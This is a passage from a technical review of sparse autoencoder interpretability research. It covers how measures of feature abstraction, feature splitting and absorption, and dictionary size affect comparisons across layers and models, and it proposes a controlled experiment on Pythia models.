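The betrayal feature is the closest of the four to what most people mean by an abstract idea, but it ranks first on only two of the graded or judged measures. It counts as token-driven under Ma and colleagues' thresholds because inserting "betrayed" into a recipe introduces the idea of betrayal, which activates the feature. The digit feature scores highest on translation because translators keep digits. The politeness feature scores zero on both language measures, although it depends on the relationship between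 speaker and listener.

Token entropy, token injection and nonlocality all rank the repetition feature higher, because it depends on many tokens and on no particular word. Averaging the ranks would therefore not show which feature is more abstract, since the average would mostly depend on how many measures of this kind someone included.

### Depth profiles side by side

The measures also give different answers about layers. The published curves come from different models and dictionaries, so only their shapes are comparable.

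| Measure | Models | Input to middle | Middle to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Pythia | Rises | Keeps rising |
| Translation overlap | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Rises | Falls |
| Language entropy | Harrasse and colleagues' 12-layer models | Rises | Falls |
| Nonlocality | Gemma, Llama, Qwen | Rises | Levels off |
| Share of features that promote related words | Gemma 2 | Falls | Rises |

The four measures based on what activates a feature all rise through the first half of the model, so on these measures it is reasonable to say that later layers in that half are more abstract. In the second half, token entropy keeps rising, language sharing usually falls and nonlocality barely changes. The continued rise in token entropy may not reflect greater abstraction, because token entropy would also rise if features became less coherent.

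A single study can produce several of these shapes. In the 300-sentence study, Karne measured feature overlap at all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The English-Russian overlap dropped in the first layer or two, climbed to 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. The overlap between English sentences and their English paraphrases stayed roughly flat, while that between Serbian in its two alphabets stayed high until a sharp drop near the output.

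In Karne's test of individual features, English paraphrases and Serbian translations led to opposite conclusions about which layer was more abstract. Features selected for firing in both English and Russian failed to fire on an English rewording 14.8% of the time at layer 16, but only 7.3% of the time at layer 53. For the same sentences in Serbian, the failure rate rose from 21.0% to 30.1%. The later features were less tied to English wording but worse at detecting the same content in Serbian.

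### Splitting and absorption

Changing the dictionary size causes a different problem, because the features change while the model stays the same. A larger dictionary can split a broad feature into narrower ones, as it did with San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet. It can also lead to absorption, in which a broad feature stops firing on some of its cases because a narrower feature fires instead. The standard example is a feature for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a special case of splitting, in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

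The sparsity penalty encourages absorption whenever one concept implies another. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about a dog contains both. Two separate features can reconstruct the activation exactly, each with a value of 1, with a total penalty of $2\lambda$. If the dog feature's direction instead includes the animal direction, it has a length of 1.41, and the dog feature alone reconstructs the activation with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. The animal feature then still fires on cats and horses, but not on dogs.

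*A is for Absorption* (2024) gives a general proof for such pairs. A number $\delta$ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption, and reconstruction is perfect throughout. With the penalty used here, which counts the length of each direction, the cost of a dog text is

$$\lambda\left[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right],$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only dictionaries of this one form, so it does not establish that the best possible dictionary would absorb.

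Absorption can make an abstract feature look tied to specific wording. Suppose a treason feature has absorbed part of the betrayal feature. If a paraphrase replaces "betrayed his country" with "committed treason", the betrayal feature switches off and fails the test, even though the dictionary still represents the idea in another feature. The same can happen in translation if another feature fires for the French word instead.

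Researchers usually measure absorption with first letters, because the correct answer is known for every word. Shi and colleagues cite average rates of up to about 35%, which increase with dictionary size and stricter sparsity. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) confirms both trends across three dictionary sizes. Absorption never exceeded 7.8% in SAEs of the standard ReLU design. But in the sparsest of these, the main features for a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of its words and no other feature covered the rest, so absorption was low partly because there was no good letter feature to absorb.

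The word also now covers several things. *HiPACE* (2026) separates three questions: whether the dictionary has a feature aligned with the broad concept, whether a narrower feature fires on a given input, and whether a feature skips part of its own category. A new design can improve results on one without improving the others. Skipped cases matter most for abstraction because they directly affect paraphrase and translation tests.

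Small dictionaries also distort features through what Shi and colleagues describe as hedging, in which a dictionary with too few features merges concepts that tend to occur together. The merging gets stronger as the dictionary shrinks. A merged feature for weddings and hotels would have higher token entropy than a feature for either one, but it would not be more abstract.

No dictionary size is therefore neutral, although some settings may be better than others. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested dictionaries of different sizes on small networks trained on artificial tasks, where the number of meaningful features has a known limit. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the number of features stopped growing as the dictionary expanded, but with a very weak penalty it kept growing at every size tested. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, so it is much harder to tell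 when a dictionary has started dividing features unnecessarily. A lower training loss does not show that a larger dictionary is better. Shi and colleagues cite an artificial dataset on which a random dictionary of 1,000 features has a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary.

### How splitting changes an average

Suppose a small dictionary has two features. One fires equally on the seven days of the week, so its token entropy is 2.81 bits, and it is active on 0.7% of tokens. The other fires equally on 64 words about cooking, so its entropy is 6 bits, and it is active on 1% of tokens. The unweighted average of the two entropies is 4.40 bits.

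A larger dictionary keeps the cooking feature but has a separate feature for each day of the week. The seven day features each have an entropy of 0 bits and the cooking feature has 6, so the average over the eight features is 6/8 = 0.75 bits. By this measure abstraction has almost vanished, although the language model and the text are the same.

Weighting each feature by how often it fires reduces the effect. The average for the small dictionary becomes

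$$\frac{0.7 \times 2.81 + 1.0 \times 6}{1.7} = 4.69 \text{ bits},$$

and for the larger one it is 6/1.7 = 3.53 bits. The fall is now 1.16 bits instead of 3.65, because the seven day features together have no more weight than the weekday feature they replaced.

| Dictionary | Features | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weekday feature | 2 | 4.40 | 4.69 |
| A Sunday feature absorbs one day | 3 | 2.86 | 4.44 |
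| Seven day features | 8 | 0.75 | 3.53 |
| Weekday feature and seven day features | 9 | 0.98 | 3.32 |

The last row shows the limits of weighting. That dictionary still has the broad weekday feature, but its weighted average is the lowest because each day of the week now activates a narrow feature as well as the broad one. Weighting also gives a few very frequent features a large influence, as it did for the late layers in Harrasse and colleagues' language entropy curves.

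Another option is to pool the features that come from the same broad feature. Treating the seven day features as a single unit gives 2.81 bits again. Pooling requires a reliable way to match the features in a large dictionary to the features they come from in a small one.

### Split features and new ones

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and compared their decoder directions. They counted a feature in a larger dictionary as similar if its cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller dictionary was above 0.7, and as novel otherwise. About 65% of features were similar and 35% were novel.

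Adding features one at a time from the 1,536-feature dictionary to the 768-feature dictionary checked the division between novel and similar features. Of the 657 novel features, 628 reduced the reconstruction error. Of the 879 similar features, 598 increased it, because the smaller dictionary already represented most of the same information. A feature for "make sure" was novel, while a feature for "with" had a near-copy in the smaller dictionary.

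The average abstraction of a larger dictionary can change both because it splits some existing features and because it adds others for things the smaller dictionary missed. Bussmann and Leask did not measure whether the new features are more or less abstract than the old ones.

The 0.7 threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, could also misclassify features produced by splitting. They found that a weekday feature in the smallest dictionary split into individual days in the one with 49,152 features, and that the weekday feature's direction was close to the average of the day features' directions. If the seven day directions were perpendicular, each would have a similarity of only $1/\sqrt{7} \approx 0.38$ to their average, and all seven would count as novel. They would need a similarity of about 0.4 to each other to count as descendants under the rule. Adding one of the perpendicular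 features would still reduce the error, so the reconstruction check would not reveal the mistake. A better matching rule would also compare the texts on which features fire.

Sparsity stayed fairly constant in these dictionaries, with 35 features active per token in the smallest and 42 to 44 in most of the others, so comparing sizes is fairly straightforward. Comparisons with the combined dictionaries built by collecting novel features are less so. One with 10,485 features had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of similar size, so its better reconstruction is hard to interpret.

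### Sensitivity in larger dictionaries

If larger dictionaries have more absorption, their features should miss more of the texts they ought to fire on. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using written explanations of the features. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a given feature and asked it to write similar passages that varied in the same ways. A feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new passages on which it fires.

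Among 29 public dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Reweighting the features so that every dictionary had the same distribution of firing rates did not remove the decline. The decline also appeared in seven types of smaller SAE for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, including one designed to prevent absorption.

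The generated passages seem to be fair tests. People who didn't know where the passages came from rated 62 that had failed to activate their feature. They judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

The filtering makes the comparison between sizes harder to interpret. Tian and colleagues shortened each example to the activating token and ten tokens on either side, and kept only features that still fired on at least 90% of their shortened examples. This removed 51% of features from the smallest dictionaries and 79% from the largest. The decline appeared with other cutoffs too, but the excluded features may be the most interesting for abstraction, because some may need more than ten tokens of earlier text. In that case, the larger dictionaries would have more context-dependent features as well as less sensitive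 ones.

These results also seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that dictionary size hardly mattered and that allowing more active features made rare features less sensitive. Tian and colleagues found slightly higher sensitivity when more features were active. But Huang and colleagues compared only small dictionaries, and used rare features and averaged activations. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and testing them would require a single experiment that uses both methods.

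A fall in sensitivity shows that features cover their own range less completely, whatever that range is. Sensitivity does not itself measure abstraction, since a feature for the word "watermelon" could have a perfect score.

### A dictionary with two levels

A dictionary's design can matter as much as its size. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary in which each broad feature has its own small set of narrower ones. The narrower features can fire only when their broad feature does, and at most one in each set can fire at a time. For instance, one broad feature for marriage has narrower features for divorce and engagement.

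They expected this design to reduce duplication between languages, such as separate features for a French full stop and an English one. To test this, they translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and recorded the eight strongest features on the last token of each version. When comparing two versions, they counted the features that appeared in only one of the two lists, which gives 0 for identical lists and 16 for lists with nothing in common. The table shows the average counts and converts them into approximate translation overlaps.

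| Languages | Differing features, ordinary | Differing features, two-level | Overlap, ordinary | Overlap, two-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and French | 9.77 | 8.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| English and German | 10.94 | 9.37 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| French and Spanish | 7.17 | 5.75 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The two-level dictionary had more overlap in all six language pairs. Both kinds of dictionary came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and had the same training data, so the gain did not come from the language model. A difference in overlap of 0.07 to 0.09 between two models could therefore come entirely from their dictionaries. Muchane and colleagues tested only this layer and model. They also did not report the overlap for unrelated passages, so part of the gain may come from broad features that fire on almost anything.

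### What has to stay fixed

A fair comparison between models has to control at least seven things besides the factor of interest:

- The tokenizer affects token entropy most. It may matter less for overlap. In Karne's data, the Cyrillic version of a Serbian sentence had 5.4 more tokens than the Latin version on average, but this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two.
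- The text should be the same in every condition, with equal amounts of each language.
- Layers should match in relative depth. Layer 12 is near the middle of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, but less than a third of the way through the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B.
- Sparsity should match, preferably at several levels. *SAEBench* recommends testing values of L0 from 20 to 200, because many scores change with sparsity. Equal sparsity doesn't guarantee equal reconstruction, so a study should report both.
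- The number of training tokens should match, although even this leaves a difference. With 64 features active per token and a billion training tokens, a feature fires about 3.9 million times on average in a dictionary of 16,384 and only 61,000 times in one of a million.
- Dead features should not count toward an average. In *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of image-segmentation models, the largest dictionaries had a much higher share of them.
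- The sampling rule should select comparable features. Requiring 15 examples from a fixed amount of text excludes rare features, for example, and larger dictionaries may have more of those.

When models differ in width, their dictionaries can be matched by features per dimension or by total number of features. Heap and colleagues used 64 features per dimension throughout, so larger models had larger dictionaries. Karne's main comparison used 16,384 features for every Gemma model, which is about 14 per dimension in the 1-billion-parameter model and 3 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Matching features per dimension may cause extra splitting in the larger models, while matching the total may cause merging. Neither method is obviously right, so a good study should include both.

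Sparsity and dictionary size can also easily change together. *Tree SAE* (2026) compares two dictionary designs at about 6,000 and 49,000 features, and scales L0 in proportion to size. This comparison can show which design does better at each size, but not how size alone affects absorption.

### What published comparisons varied

The table lists the factors that each study varied and the main obstacle to separating them.

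| Study | Measure | Layers | Models | Dictionary sizes | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | Token entropy | Many | Five sizes of Pythia | Side checks in two models | Size grew with the model |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Translation overlap | All | Two Claude models | Not varied separately | Each model had its own dictionary |
| Lin and colleagues | Nonlocality | Many | Gemma, Llama and Qwen | Not varied separately | Dictionaries differed by model |
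| Karne | Overlap across wording, alphabet and language | All | Three Gemma models, one Llama | Two, in one model | Size and model not crossed |
| Tian and colleagues | Sensitivity | One per model | Two | From 4,000 to a million | Filtering removed more features at larger sizes |
| Bussmann and Leask | Similarity between dictionaries | One in GPT-2 | Mainly GPT-2 | Eight | No measure of abstraction |
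| Muchane and colleagues | Features that differ between translations | One | One | Compared designs instead | No unrelated-text baseline |
| *SAEBench* | Absorption and others | Three per model | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Four | No measure of abstraction |

As of December 2026, no published study appears to vary layer, model and dictionary size together while measuring abstraction. Karne comes closest, covering every layer of several models. In the largest model, the four comparisons kept the same order with a dictionary 16 times as large. But without the same check on the smaller models, the study can't show whether dictionary size affects small and large models differently. *SAEBench* varies all three factors, but it measures absorption, explanation quality and usefulness instead of abstraction.

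### An experiment that could separate the factors

The Pythia models are well suited to such an experiment because they share a tokenizer and training data, and their starting weights are public. Three of them, with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, have activations of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions. Each width is double the last, so one grid can include both ways of matching dictionary size.

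The grid would combine the three models with three depths and four dictionary sizes (16,384, 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072). Comparing all three models at 32,768 features keeps the number of features fixed. Comparing the smallest model at 16,384, the middle one at 32,768 and the largest at 65,536 keeps the ratio fixed at 32 features per dimension. The depths would be one-sixth, one-half and five-sixths of the way through each model, or layers 1, 3 and 5 of the 6-layer model and layers 4, 12 and 20 of the two 24-layer models.

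That makes 36 combinations. Training three dictionaries for each, from different random starting values, and repeating everything on models with random weights gives 36 × 3 × 2 = 216 dictionaries. *SAEBench* trained over 200, so a well-equipped research group could train this many. All 216 would keep the same number of features active and use the same training text. Another 36 dictionaries with a different sparsity would show whether the results depend on sparsity.

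Repeated runs are essential because the features can change from one run to the next. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 6% to 71% of features recur when the same SAE starts from different random values, depending on the layer and model, with about 64 features active in every case. Massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest, can confound such comparisons, so the analysis should run with and without the positions where they occur.

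The researchers would draw 1,000 live features at random from each dictionary, and the same number of firings for each feature. They would compute nonlocality, paraphrase robustness, token entropy over whole words, and the response to token injection, using random tokens as the control for injection. For each measure, they would report the unweighted average, the average weighted by firing rate, and the average after pooling features that descend from the same feature in the smallest dictionary.

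A standard model for such data splits each dictionary's score into parts:

$$Y = \mu + L + M + D + LM + LD + MD + LMD + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $L$, $M$ and $D$ are the main effects of layer, model and dictionary size. Each combined term is an interaction, the extra effect of a particular combination, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between runs. The unit of analysis should be the dictionary, because features from the same training run are not independent samples.

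Suppose average token entropy in a small dictionary is 3 bits at the middle layer and 4 bits at the late layer, while in a large dictionary it is 2.5 bits at both. The main effect of depth is 0.5 bits, the average of 1 and 0. Reporting only that figure would suggest that later features are somewhat more varied at both dictionary sizes, when the difference exists only in the small dictionary. The interaction term between depth and dictionary size would show this, but estimating it requires testing more than one size.

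Comparing the trained models with the random-weight models would show which effects depend on training. If token entropy falls by the same amount in both as the dictionary grows, the fall probably comes from how SAEs divide activations. If nonlocality rises with depth only in the trained models, training is the more likely cause. Subtracting the random model's score from the trained model's, separately for each combination of depth, model and dictionary size, would estimate the effect of training.

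Pythia's training data are mostly English, so the language measures need other models. Public dictionaries exist for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which share a tokenizer, and *SAEBench* evaluated them at four sizes from about 16,000 to a million features. Running Karne's sentences through these dictionaries would measure translation overlap across layers, models and dictionary sizes without any new training. The dictionaries do not come with repeated runs or random-weight versions, and their sparsity levels match only approximately, so small differences would be hard to trust. But if overlap peaked in the middle layers of both models at all four sizes, that would be good evidence that dictionary size does not cause the peak.
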